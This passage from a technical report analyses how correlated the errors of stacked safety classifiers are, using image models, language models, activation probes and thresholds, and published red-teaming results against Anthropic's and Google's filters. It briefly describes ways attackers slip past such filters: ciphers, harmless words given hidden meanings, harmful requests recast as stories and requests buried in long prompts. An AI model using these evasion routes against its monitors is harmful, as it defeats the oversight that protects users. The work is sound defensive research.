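The lowest correlations come from CLIP and ALIGN, which learned to match pictures with captions from very large web collections. Their φ with ResNet-50 ranges from 0.37 to 0.54. The fourth network in the last row, another vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, has a φ of 0.65. That is no lower than for the vision transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet, so more data of a similar kind didn't help here, and the data have to be really different. However, CLIP and ALIGN also had different objectives and architectures, so these figures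 don't show how much the data alone contributed. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues note that the models with the least correlated errors tended to differ in both data and objective.

Other results also suggest that the training data mattered. CLIP did better than ResNet-50 on human-made objects and worse on animals and other natural subjects. It differed in a similar way from SimCLR, which has a related training objective but was trained on ImageNet. Networks that differed from ResNet-50 only in architecture also had strengths, but these weren't concentrated in any particular group of categories. If safety layers behave in the same way, a new pretrained model might catch a whole type of harm that the old one misses, such as fraud or weapons, while a new architecture would catch scattered examples.

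Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also compared ResNet-50's features with those of six networks using CKA, the similarity measure in Yunis's penalty for pushing internal features apart. CKA tracked the overlap in errors poorly, so a developer who picks a second model by comparing activations still has to test its decisions.

### The effect of training on the same labels

Two of the three least correlated networks are "zero-shot" classifiers, which assign a picture to the category whose name fits it best. They have never trained on ImageNet's labels, an advantage that safety layers in this setting lack. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also tested versions with a final classifier trained on those labels. Comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of what happens when a second, different pretrained model learns from the same labelled set as the first.

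| Pretrained model | Own error rate | φ with ResNet-50 | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S, zero-shot | 36.8% | 0.40 | 16.8% |
| CLIP-S, trained on the labels | 24.3% | 0.54 | 15.5% |
| CLIP-L, zero-shot | 23.4% | 0.40 | 12.8% |
| CLIP-L, trained on the labels | 15.0% | 0.50 | 11.0% |
| ALIGN, zero-shot | 24.5% | 0.37 | 12.5% |
| ALIGN, trained on the labels | 15.3% | 0.48 | 11.0% |

Training on the shared labels raised φ in all three cases. It also reduced the share of pictures that both networks got wrong, because the newly trained classifier made far fewer errors. This supports giving every layer the whole labelled set. A developer who looked only at φ would have chosen the zero-shot versions and had more joint failures.

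The safety equivalent of a zero-shot classifier is a language model that judges text from a written policy without labelled examples. Such a layer might also avoid some of the mistakes in the labels, but this helps little in the ImageNet test because the test pictures have the same kind of labels. The comparison is also limited because only the final classifier learned from the labels, whereas developers often fine-tune an entire guard model, which might bring its errors closer to those of the other layers.

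### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

Error inconsistency is a poor guide to how well two models complement each other when one is much more accurate. MPL, the most accurate network in the study, misclassified only 9.8% of the pictures. Its error inconsistency with ResNet-50 was 17.4%, slightly higher than for the version of CLIP-S trained on the labels, but 13.7 of those percentage points come from the gap between the two networks' error rates. ResNet-50 also misclassified about 81% of the pictures that MPL got wrong (a φ/φmax of about 0.75). As a second layer behind MPL, it would therefore catch only about a fifth of MPL's errors, and averaging the two networks' scores gave a lower accuracy than MPL had alone.

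A weaker model can still improve an ensemble if it has learned something different. The zero-shot version of ALIGN classifies 75.5% of the pictures correctly and EfficientNet-B3 classifies 80.9% correctly, but together they reached 84.9%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also started with a model that had 82.9% accuracy, added only models below 78%, and got an ensemble with 86.7% accuracy. These ensembles averaged their models' scores. Under the any-flag rule, a weak layer would also add its false alarms to the system's total.

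### Stronger models or more varied ones

A developer who uses different architectures for variety may pick a weaker model when a stronger one was available. Abe and colleagues examined this tradeoff in a second experiment, separate from their tests of penalties.

They started with 304 trained networks, covering 31 architectures on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories) and 92 on ImageNet. They formed 1,477 mixed ensembles by randomly picking four networks of similar quality, and compared these with 25 ensembles whose four networks shared an architecture. They measured diversity as the difference between the average member's cross-entropy and the ensemble's. They repeated the comparison on pictures from other sources and on artificially corrupted pictures.

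When the members were equally good, ensembles that mixed architectures usually did slightly better than those with only one. But the best ensembles overall had the best members, even though those members made nearly identical predictions. Strong architectures differed much less from one another than weak ones did, so mixing helped less as the networks improved. By contrast, the best random forests, which combine many decision trees, were the most diverse ones.

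Abe and colleagues also made the members of an ensemble gradually wider or deeper. At first the members became more diverse and the ensemble improved. Past a certain size, diversity fell but the ensemble kept improving. They conclude that developers who want a better ensemble of large networks should use better members, even if those members are somewhat less diverse.

This doesn't contradict the results for CLIP and ALIGN, because Abe and colleagues name additional training data as an exception to the rule that diversity brings little. Their experiment offers limited evidence for ImageNet, since only 3 of the single-architecture ensembles were for that dataset. It also scored averaged predictions, so it doesn't provide a value for φ.

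For an any-flag system, the image figures imply that two layers with different architectures and a φ of 0.67 both miss 3.4% of harmful inputs if each misses 5%. Two layers with the same architecture and different seeds have a φ of 0.76, and they reach the same joint miss rate if each misses 4.5%. Lowering each layer's miss rate from 5% to 4.5% therefore reduces joint misses about as much as changing the architecture of one layer. ResNet-50 and the version of CLIP-S trained on the labels differ more, and their joint miss rate is 2.8% if each misses 5%. The two similar layers would each have to miss only about 3.7% to match that.

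### Language models from different companies

Most guard models are built on language models, and results from image experiments may not apply well to them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 language models. They used published answers to multiple-choice exam questions from two leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions.

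For exam questions that two models both got wrong, the study recorded how often they picked the same wrong answer.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer, if chosen at random | 13% | 33% |

They then used regression to estimate how this agreement depends on what two models have in common. On the Hugging Face data, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a company with 6.6 points more. On Helm, where architectures are often secret, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 13.6 points higher on Helm and about 5 points higher on Hugging Face. So two accurate models tend to make the same mistakes even if they come from different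 companies.

The figure for architecture reflects more than network design. Kim and colleagues classified each model's architecture by the name of the software class that runs it. One class, written for Meta's Llama models, also covers Falcon3 models from the United Arab Emirates and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Dozens of the models in the largest group are fine-tuned or merged versions of a few Qwen models, so they share pretrained weights too. Those shared weights probably account for some of the 7.6 points. The standard errors are also likely to be too small, because each model appears in hundreds of pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

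The résumé task is closer to what a guard model does, since each model read a text and scored it against written criteria. Kim and colleagues subtracted a human rating from each score to get the model's error, then correlated the errors between models. The correlation averaged about 0.65 for pairs of models from different companies. At that correlation, averaging two scores would remove only about 17% of the error variance. But the true correlation is probably lower, because the same human rating is subtracted from both scores, so any mistake by the human rater appears in both errors and raises the measured correlation.

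### From shared wrong answers to φ

Kim and colleagues' main measure is how often two language models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This has no direct counterpart in a safety classifier, because two layers that both miss a harmful text have both called it harmless, so their agreement is always 100%. A developer needs to know how often both layers are wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't show this, since it would be zero for two models that failed on exactly the same questions but chose different wrong options every time.

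They also ran regressions for two other agreement rates, though, and the three together give a rough φ. When at least one of two models is wrong, the models agree only if both pick the same wrong option. The share of these questions that both get wrong is therefore the agreement rate on these questions divided by the agreement rate on questions both get wrong. For an average pair from different companies on Helm, this is 24% divided by 60%, or about 40%. The two models agree on 69% of all questions, which implies that at least one is wrong on about 41% of the test and both are wrong on about 16%, which gives a φ of about 0.40.

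The same calculation for other pairs gives the following estimates.

| Pair of models | φ on Hugging Face | φ on Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Different company and architecture | 0.45 | 0.40 (architecture not recorded) |
| Same architecture, different company | 0.55 | – |
| Same company | 0.63 (same architecture too) | 0.44 |
| Different company and architecture, both models one standard deviation more accurate | 0.49 | 0.54 (architecture not recorded) |

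These values are approximate because they combine averages from separate regressions, but they suggest that the main findings still hold when the measure changes. Related models fail on more of the same questions, and so do accurate models from different companies.

Guessing may explain part of the effect of accuracy. A weak model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, and these lucky answers are independent of any other model's. This makes weak models look more independent than they would if only their knowledge were measured. Stronger models guess less often, so more of the overlap in what they don't know is visible.

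Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with the same structure as an any-flag system with many layers. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter, so an applicant got no interview only if every firm passed them over. With 20 firms ranking independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. This isn't an error rate, because some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but it gives an idea of how little the last few models add after the first few.

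### Better models and a new architecture

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the link with accuracy using a measure of their own, called CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same quality would reach. If the models give the correct answer an average probability of q₁ and q₂, and every question has k options, it is

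q₁q₂ + (1−q₁)(1−q₂)/(k−1).

The division by k − 1 is there because independent models that are both wrong will often pick different wrong options. With two options, the division has no effect. If the models also give definite answers, CAPA is identical to error consistency, which equals φ when the miss rates are equal.

With more answer options, CAPA can understate shared failures. Suppose two models each get half of a ten-option test right, fail on the same questions, and always choose different wrong answers. Their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.31. For two safety layers, error consistency would be the relevant measure.

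Goel and colleagues took 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard, sorted them by accuracy into five groups, and used CAPA to measure each model's average similarity to the models in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, on two collections of difficult questions and within individual subjects. The trend also appeared with other measures of similarity, so it doesn't depend on how CAPA treats different wrong answers.

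Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They conclude that the trend for better models to be more alike isn't explained by those models having only the hardest questions left to get wrong. Difficulty may still cause the overlap that exists at every level of accuracy, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are also common starting points for guard models.

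They also did a preliminary check of Mamba, which reads text with a running memory, whereas most language models compare each word with all the earlier ones. They concluded that such an architecture "may not be enough to increase diversity". This agrees with the image results, where changing only the architecture left φ at 0.60 or higher.

### Unexpected relatives and outliers

Company and model family don't reliably predict whether a particular pair of models will make different errors. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They know of no public statement that the two models are related. A developer who combined them because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing.

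Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found an outlier in the other direction. He compared 37 language models on about 12,000 exam questions and grouped them by how often they chose the same wrong answers. Models from the same family mostly grouped together, but Llama 3 70B Instruct was unlike every other model, including its successor and the version without instruction training. Bradley suggests it as the best choice for a relatively independent second answer. He doesn't explain why it was so different, and an error in how its answers were recorded could produce much the same result, so a developer would want to rule that out before relying on it.

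All 37 models failed on 160 of the questions, a little over 1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, they would have all failed on almost none. Some of this overlap came from mistakes in the test, however. On seven questions, all or all but one of the models gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. In six of these, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct, so strong models from different companies agreed because they were right. A rise in φ after a switch to better models may therefore come from errors in the test labels.

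Using a language model to check those labels can cause a different problem. Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge written answers without access to the correct ones, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice version right and Qwen2.5-7B only 41%. Kim and colleagues found the same tendency for models from the judge's own company. A judge related to one layer could therefore mislabel misses that the layers share as harmless, which would make the measured φ too low.

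None of these experiments used guard models fine-tuned on a common labelled set, so any figure for such models is an estimate. The language-model results suggest a φ of around 0.4 to 0.55 for pretrained models from different companies. Training the models on the same labels would probably raise φ, as it did for CLIP and ALIGN. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful inputs, a φ of 0.5 means they both miss about 2.6%. That is lower than the 3.9% for a new seed, but still about ten times the rate for independent layers.

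## Different representations of the same conversation

Two layers can also receive the same conversation in different forms, called representations or views. Every layer still trains on every labelled example, and the developer changes only the input paired with each label.

| Representation | What the layer receives | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's text | Harm that appears only in the response |
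| Response | The model's text | Meanings that depend on the prompt |
| Whole exchange | Both | Harm that both sides disguise well |
| Translation or paraphrase | Another model's rewording | Details that the rewording loses |
| Characters | Single letters and symbols, instead of the words and word fragments (tokens) that language models use | Meanings that depend on long stretches of text |
| Activations | The numbers that the guarded model computes as it reads and writes | Whatever the guarded model fails to understand |

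Translating a conversation into English adds no facts about it, but it can help a layer that handles English much better than the original language. Similarly, a layer that reads characters might recognise a deliberately misspelt word whose tokens are very different from the usual ones.

Changing the view can make some of the labels wrong. Suppose an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful response, and annotators mark the exchange harmful. A layer trained only on prompts then learns to classify the innocent-looking prompt as harmful, and may flag similar prompts from other users.

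### Views that are independent given the label

Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell described the ideal case in 1998. They classified web pages using two views, the words on the page and the words in links that pointed to it. Their theory assumed that either view alone was enough to classify a page, and that the views were independent given the label. For safety layers, the second assumption would mean that once we know a conversation is harmful, seeing one view of it would not help us predict the other.

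Blum and Mitchell used these assumptions to train two classifiers on unlabelled pages, with each classifier labelling examples for the other. Independence given the label also makes the layers' misses independent. Each layer's decision depends only on its own view, so if the views are independent among harmful conversations, the decisions are too, and φ is 0 whatever classifiers the developer trains. The same holds for harmless conversations, so false alarms would also be independent, which is a disadvantage under the any-flag rule.

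Real conversations don't meet this condition. A user who writes in a cipher and asks for a reply in the same cipher disguises the prompt and the response together. If a tenth of harmful conversations are disguised this way, φ can reach 0.30, as in the earlier example of easy and hard inputs.

Milder shared difficulties matter much less. Suppose half of harmful conversations are about fraud and half about weapons, and each layer misses 2% of the first group and 8% of the second. The prompt and the response always share a topic, so the views are far from independent. But if the layers fail independently within each topic, φ is only 0.02. The views therefore don't need to be fully independent, as long as they don't share the few conditions under which layers fail badly.

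### Harm that only the whole exchange shows

Some conversations break both of Blum and Mitchell's assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks on Anthropic's previous classifiers in which the prompt gave harmless words a hidden meaning, for example by referring to chemicals as food flavourings. A layer given only the response to such a prompt receives text that resembles a recipe.

In a simplified version, the prompt gives a hidden meaning to either word A or word B, and the response gives instructions that mention one of the two words. The exchange is harmful only if the response mentions the word that was given the hidden meaning. Suppose the four combinations are equally common.

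| Word with a hidden meaning | Word in the response | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | yes |
| A | B | no |
| B | A | no |
| B | B | yes |

Half of the exchanges with each prompt are harmful, and so are half of those with each response, so neither the prompt nor the response alone gives any information about the label. The best any-flag pair would flag prompts that redefine A and responses that mention B. It catches both harmful combinations but also blocks one of the two harmless ones. In real traffic, harmless recipes far outnumber disguised ones, so no developer could accept that many false alarms, and both layers would have to let these exchanges pass. The joint miss rate then can't fall below the share of harmful exchanges that take this form, much as with a gap in the labelling policy. A single layer that reads both the prompt and the response can classify all four combinations correctly.

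Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced separate classifiers for prompts and responses with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response alongside the prompt while the model is still writing. They then paid people to attack each system, a practice known as red-teaming, and counted the attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The attackers found 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one.

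The rate fell by about half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four successful attacks, and chance alone would have produced two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to read responses than the old system, so it took about 50% more compute to run, and the two systems guarded different Claude models. Still, the result gives no reason to think that two layers with separate views are safer than one layer with both views.

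### Random feature subsets and the cost of hiding information

An older way to give classifiers different views of the input is the random subspace method, which Tin Kam Ho published in 1998. Each decision tree trains on all the examples but uses only a random subset of their features, which makes the trees differ.

Hiding features makes each classifier weaker, and in safety layers this loss can outweigh the benefit of added independence. For example, a layer might add up many equally useful clues, each with independent, normally distributed noise, and miss 5% of harmful inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. If the clues are instead split evenly between two layers, the layers' noise is unrelated, so φ is exactly 0.

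| System, with a total false alarm rate of 1% | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|
| One layer with all the clues | 5% |
| One layer with half of the clues | 31% |
| Two layers with half each, any-flag rule | 17% |
| Two layers with half each, scores averaged | 5% |

The two layers fail independently, but under the any-flag rule, where a flag from either layer is enough, they miss over three times as many harmful inputs as one layer that reads everything. Averaging their scores only brings the miss rate back to 5%, because the averaged score again combines every clue.

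Several sentences in a conversation may each show that a request is harmful, so a layer that reads only half of the conversation might lose little accuracy. But then the two halves contain much the same evidence, and the layers' misses are likely to be correlated. It is therefore hard to make the layers strongly independent by hiding part of the conversation from each one without losing accuracy.

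In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, activation probes did worse when some of the language model's internal data was hidden from them. A language model processes each token in a series of stages and produces a long list of numbers at each one. The best probe used the numbers from every stage, and about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. Probes that used only every second or every fourth stage did worse.

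A view that adds information avoids this problem. Activations may add information because they reflect what the guarded model learned during training, which a small text classifier may not have learned.

### How Anthropic trains its probe

Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe. At each token, it multiplies every activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a score z, which a standard formula converts into a probability of harm. The guarded model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe that uses activations from every stage of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

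The probe must be able to stop a harmful response partway through, but each training label describes a whole exchange. An exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs and turn harmful only at the end. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for correctly giving those opening paragraphs a low score.

Two changes to training address this. First, the probe's score at each token becomes the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd word can't trigger a flag. Second, training gives more weight to the points where this averaged score is high:

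weight at point t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all points).

Suppose an exchange has three points with scores of −4, −4 and 2. The last one gets 99.5% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.15, compared with 2.72 if all points counted equally, so the low early scores add very little to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores give a loss of 2.12 instead of 0.72. The loss is therefore high for even one confident false alarm, which makes sense because a single flag is enough to cut off a response. Each change reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

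Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the probabilities that a text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, gave to each exchange, rather than on the original labels. This could pass the text classifier's mistakes on to the probe and raise φ. They report that training on the original labels worked about equally well, so a developer who wants the probe to be more independent of the text classifier could use those instead.

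### A probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared three classifiers trained on the same kind of data. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the guarded model. The "small" text classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the "extra-small" one was based on an internal model about a third that size. The test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks had never appeared in the training data.

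On its own, the probe stopped more attacks than the extra-small text classifier and almost as many as the small one. Averaging the scores of the probe and the small text classifier gave the lowest attack success rate, substantially better than either alone, while averaging the two text classifiers' scores brought only a modest gain. Every system was set to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so the better pair's advantage didn't come from more false alarms on that traffic. However, the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests.

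Each pair's weights were chosen on the test set, which makes all the combined results look slightly too good. This probably matters little for the pair that includes the probe, because equal weights did nearly as well.

To explain the gain, Cunningham and colleagues ordered the attack exchanges by each classifier's score and measured how well the positions in two classifiers' lists correlated, which is called rank correlation. The probe and the small text classifier had a lower rank correlation than the two text classifiers had with each other. Noise can't easily explain this result. A weak classifier's noisy scores can lower its rank correlation with others, but the probe was more accurate than the extra-small text classifier.

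The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the view, though. The probe also differed from the two text classifiers in its pretrained model, its training loss and its much simpler final classifier. A cleaner test would add a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. If its scores differed from the small classifier's as much as the probe's did, the choice of pretrained model would explain the result.

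### Rank correlation and joint misses

Cunningham and colleagues conclude from the rank correlations that probes and text classifiers make more independent errors. But a rank correlation depends on all 7,000 exchanges, while joint misses depend only on the few with the lowest scores.

Suppose each of two layers misses the 100 exchanges it scores lowest. If both layers put the same 100 at the bottom but order the other 6,900 in unrelated ways, the rank correlation is about 0.04, but φ is 1. Now suppose both layers rank the exchanges identically, except that the lowest 100 in one layer swap places with the next-lowest 100 in the other. The rank correlation is above 0.999, but the layers never miss the same exchange.

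Real scores are unlikely to behave in either way. If two layers' scores follow a joint bell curve and each layer misses 5% of attacks, a rank correlation of 0.79 corresponds to a φ of about 0.47, and a rank correlation of 0.48 to a φ of about 0.20. A lower rank correlation is therefore some evidence of a lower φ. But this may not hold for the lowest scores, for instance if one kind of disguise defeats both layers completely.

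The drop in successful attacks is stronger evidence that the probe helps, because it measures what gets through. We still can't calculate φ from it, because averaging the scores doesn't show which attacks each layer would have missed at its own threshold.

### The production system

In Anthropic's production system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a text classifier. For those exchanges, the system averages the probe's score with the classifier's. The table compares this system with the earlier ones. Compute is relative to the old pair of prompt and response classifiers, and an attack is successful if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions.

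| System | Compute | Successful attacks per 1,000 queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier and response classifier | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first published version of Anthropic's classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.38%. The new system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.0.

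The saving is clear, but it is uncertain whether the new system is more secure than the two text classifiers in the third row. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the new system and made 198,000 attempts, one of which counted as a successful attack. We would expect 1.7 successes at the rate in the third row, and would see one or none about half the time. The new system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two text classifiers did, so part of any gain could come from stricter thresholds. The test on 7,000 fixed attacks, with equal refusal rates, is better evidence for the probe.

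As with the confirm rule, the text classifier can't correct the probe's worst misses, because it never runs on those exchanges. Averaging both scores on all traffic would avoid this problem but would require running the text classifier on every exchange.

An earlier experiment suggests that this kind of screening can sometimes improve decisions as well as save money. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues screened prompts with a cheap classifier, such as a probe, and sent the suspicious ones to their strongest text classifier. The two stages together often did slightly better than the strong classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors: the first stage removed many harmless prompts that the second would have flagged by mistake. If they are right, the benefit came from differences in false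 alarms, and the result is little evidence about whether the classifiers missed different attacks.

### Probes and text classifiers at Google

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the probes with Gemini models that read the same prompts as text and followed written instructions for classifying them. One of these was Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, so the comparison holds the pretrained model constant, which Cunningham and colleagues' comparison did not. (The probe trained on labelled examples and the text classifier did not, so the view still isn't the only difference.)

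| Type of attack | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text | Missed by the selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Conversations that gradually turn malicious | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Requests with known evasion techniques | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Requests that another model rewrote as stories | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe did better on two types and worse on two others, but the same two types were hardest for both classifiers, which limits the gain from combining them. Suppose all five types are equally common and the classifiers fail independently within each type. Then 2.7% of attacks would get past both classifiers, compared with 1.9% if their failures were independent overall, and φ would be 0.07. Any shared difficulty within a type, such as particular stories that both classifiers miss, would raise φ further.

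The two also differed in their false alarms. Gemini wrongly flagged 14.1% of short, legitimate cybersecurity questions, and the probe wrongly flagged 6.7%. On ordinary short requests, Gemini's false alarm rate was 0.3% and the probe's was 0.7%.

Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower measured error than either classifier alone, as would be expected if the two made partly different errors. But the error ranges were wide and most of them overlapped, so the ordering could be due to chance. The error score also weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer cases missed by both classifiers.

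How a probe combines its scores across a prompt can matter as much as its use of activations. A simple linear probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of a million tokens. The selected probe, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%. A developer who paired the simple probe with a text classifier would have had almost no second layer of defense against these attacks.

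Other comparisons mainly show that probes are accurate enough to be worth combining with text classifiers, though accuracy alone doesn't determine φ. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie et al., 2025), simple probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models at recognising conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes did better than larger language models and dedicated guard models. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three collections of harmful and harmless text, for probes with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the model they read.

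### Dependence on the guarded model

A probe can detect only what the guarded model's activations represent. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), probes did no better than chance on encoded text that the guarded model couldn't decode, but could detect the harm once the model had learned the code.

This failure is often less serious than it sounds, because a model that doesn't understand a request usually can't give a useful answer to it. The dangerous requests are those that the guarded model understands and the text classifier doesn't. A probe also has the best chance of helping with these requests, especially if the guarded model is much larger than the text classifier. But a model might copy or reformat harmful material that it doesn't understand, and the user could decode the result. A probe would have little evidence of the harm, and only another layer that could read the code would catch it.

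Even when the model does understand a request, a probe may detect something other than real harm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tests probes on four language models using XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless ones with alarming wording. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, where AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The best classifier based only on words and prompt length had an AUC of 0.73, so the probes were using more than the choice of words.

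On a second collection, OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank, and at their default threshold they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. If a text classifier flags the same prompts, the overlap in false alarms helps under the any-flag rule but not under the confirm rule.

Changing the guarded model also changes the probe's inputs. The same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts when applied to models further trained on a stronger model's outputs. A developer who updates the guarded model therefore has to recalibrate the probe, and possibly retrain it, before measuring φ again. A separate text classifier can stay as it is, although the new model's responses may differ from those the classifier was trained on.

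## Different decision thresholds

The easiest way to get two layers from one trained classifier is to run it with two thresholds. The layer with the lower threshold is stricter and flags more texts, so the two often disagree. But this disagreement doesn't help, because neither layer can correct the other's mistakes.

### Two thresholds on one score

Let s(x) be the classifier's score for a text x. The stricter layer flags x if s(x) > t₁, and the more lenient layer flags x if s(x) > t₂, where t₂ > t₁. If the stricter layer misses a harmful text, then s(x) ≤ t₁ < t₂, so the lenient layer misses it too. If the lenient layer flags a harmless text, then s(x) > t₂ > t₁, so the stricter layer also flags it.

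The pair flags the same texts as the stricter layer alone (those with s(x) > t₁) under the any-flag rule, and the same texts as the lenient layer alone (those with s(x) > t₂) under the confirm rule. The same proof applies if one layer rescales the score, for example into a calibrated probability, because rescaling keeps the texts in the same order.

φ can make such a pair look fairly independent. If the stricter layer misses 1% of harmful inputs and the lenient layer misses 5%, they jointly miss 1%, and

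φ = (0.01 − 0.01 × 0.05) / √(0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.44.

That φ is about as low as the estimates for language models from different companies. But φ/φmax, which divides φ by its largest possible value given the two miss rates, is 1, and the lenient layer catches nothing that the stricter one misses. Moving the thresholds further apart makes φ even more misleading, and it falls to 0.20 with miss rates of 1% and 20%.

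A cleverer combination rule wouldn't help either. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007), in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, prove that when classifiers' flags are nested in this way, no rule does better than using one of the classifiers or switching at random between such simple options. Their proof assumes that texts with higher scores are more likely to be harmful. If they aren't, a rule that flags only a middle band of scores could help, but so could correcting the score.

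### Thresholds for each kind of harm

Some classifiers give a text a separate score for each kind of harm, such as weapons or fraud, and a developer can set a different threshold for each. This changes how weapons texts rank against fraud texts, but not how texts rank within either kind. A single threshold that flags a weapons text scoring 0.4 also flags a fraud text scoring 0.7. Thresholds of 0.3 for weapons and 0.8 for fraud flag only the weapons text.

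Different thresholds for each category are useful when some harms are worse than others. But they don't turn one classifier into two useful layers, even though φ/φmax can make it look as if they do. Suppose half of harmful texts are about weapons and half about fraud, and that the classifier misses 2% of each kind at a low threshold and 8% at a high one. Layer A uses the low threshold for weapons and the high one for fraud, while layer B does the reverse. Each layer misses 5% of harmful texts, and together they miss 2%, so φ and φ/φmax are both 0.37.

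Yet under the any-flag rule, this pair makes the same decisions as one layer with the low threshold for both categories. To find out whether a second layer is useful, a developer has to compare the pair with the best single layer that has the same total false alarm rate.

### Different error costs during training

A developer could instead train two classifiers on the same labels but tell one of them that misses are worse. With cross-entropy, this means multiplying the loss on harmful examples by a weight w. If a text has probability η of being harmful, the output that minimises the expected loss is

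wη / (wη + 1 − η).

This output rises with η for every weight w, so the ideal classifier always ranks texts in the same order. With w = 9, a text with a 10% chance of being harmful gets an output of 0.5, so flagging outputs above 0.5 is the same as training without the weight and flagging outputs above 0.1. In this ideal case, changing the weight only moves the threshold, and the two layers' misses are nested.

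Clémençon and Vayatis (2008), in *Overlaying classifiers*, use this property to build a single ranking. They train several classifiers, weighting the errors differently in each so that each marks a different cut-off on the same underlying probability, and then overlay them.

Real classifiers can depart from this ideal if they are too limited to learn η. For example, suppose a classifier can use only one of two clues. Clue A appears in 50% of harmful texts and 5% of harmless ones, and clue B appears in 90% and 30%. If the training set has equally many texts of each kind and both errors are weighted equally, the classifier does best with clue B. If false alarms are weighted five times as heavily as misses, it does best with clue A. The two resulting classifiers rank texts differently and may miss different harmful texts. But a classifier that could use both clues would be better than either,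 so the difference comes from a weakness that a stronger model wouldn't have. As with boosting, the weights may have little effect on large networks that already fit every training example.

### Two different scores

When two layers have really different scores, their thresholds determine how much that difference affects the system's decisions. A layer misses the harmful texts it scores lowest, and on those texts the two layers' scores can be more or less closely related than they are overall.

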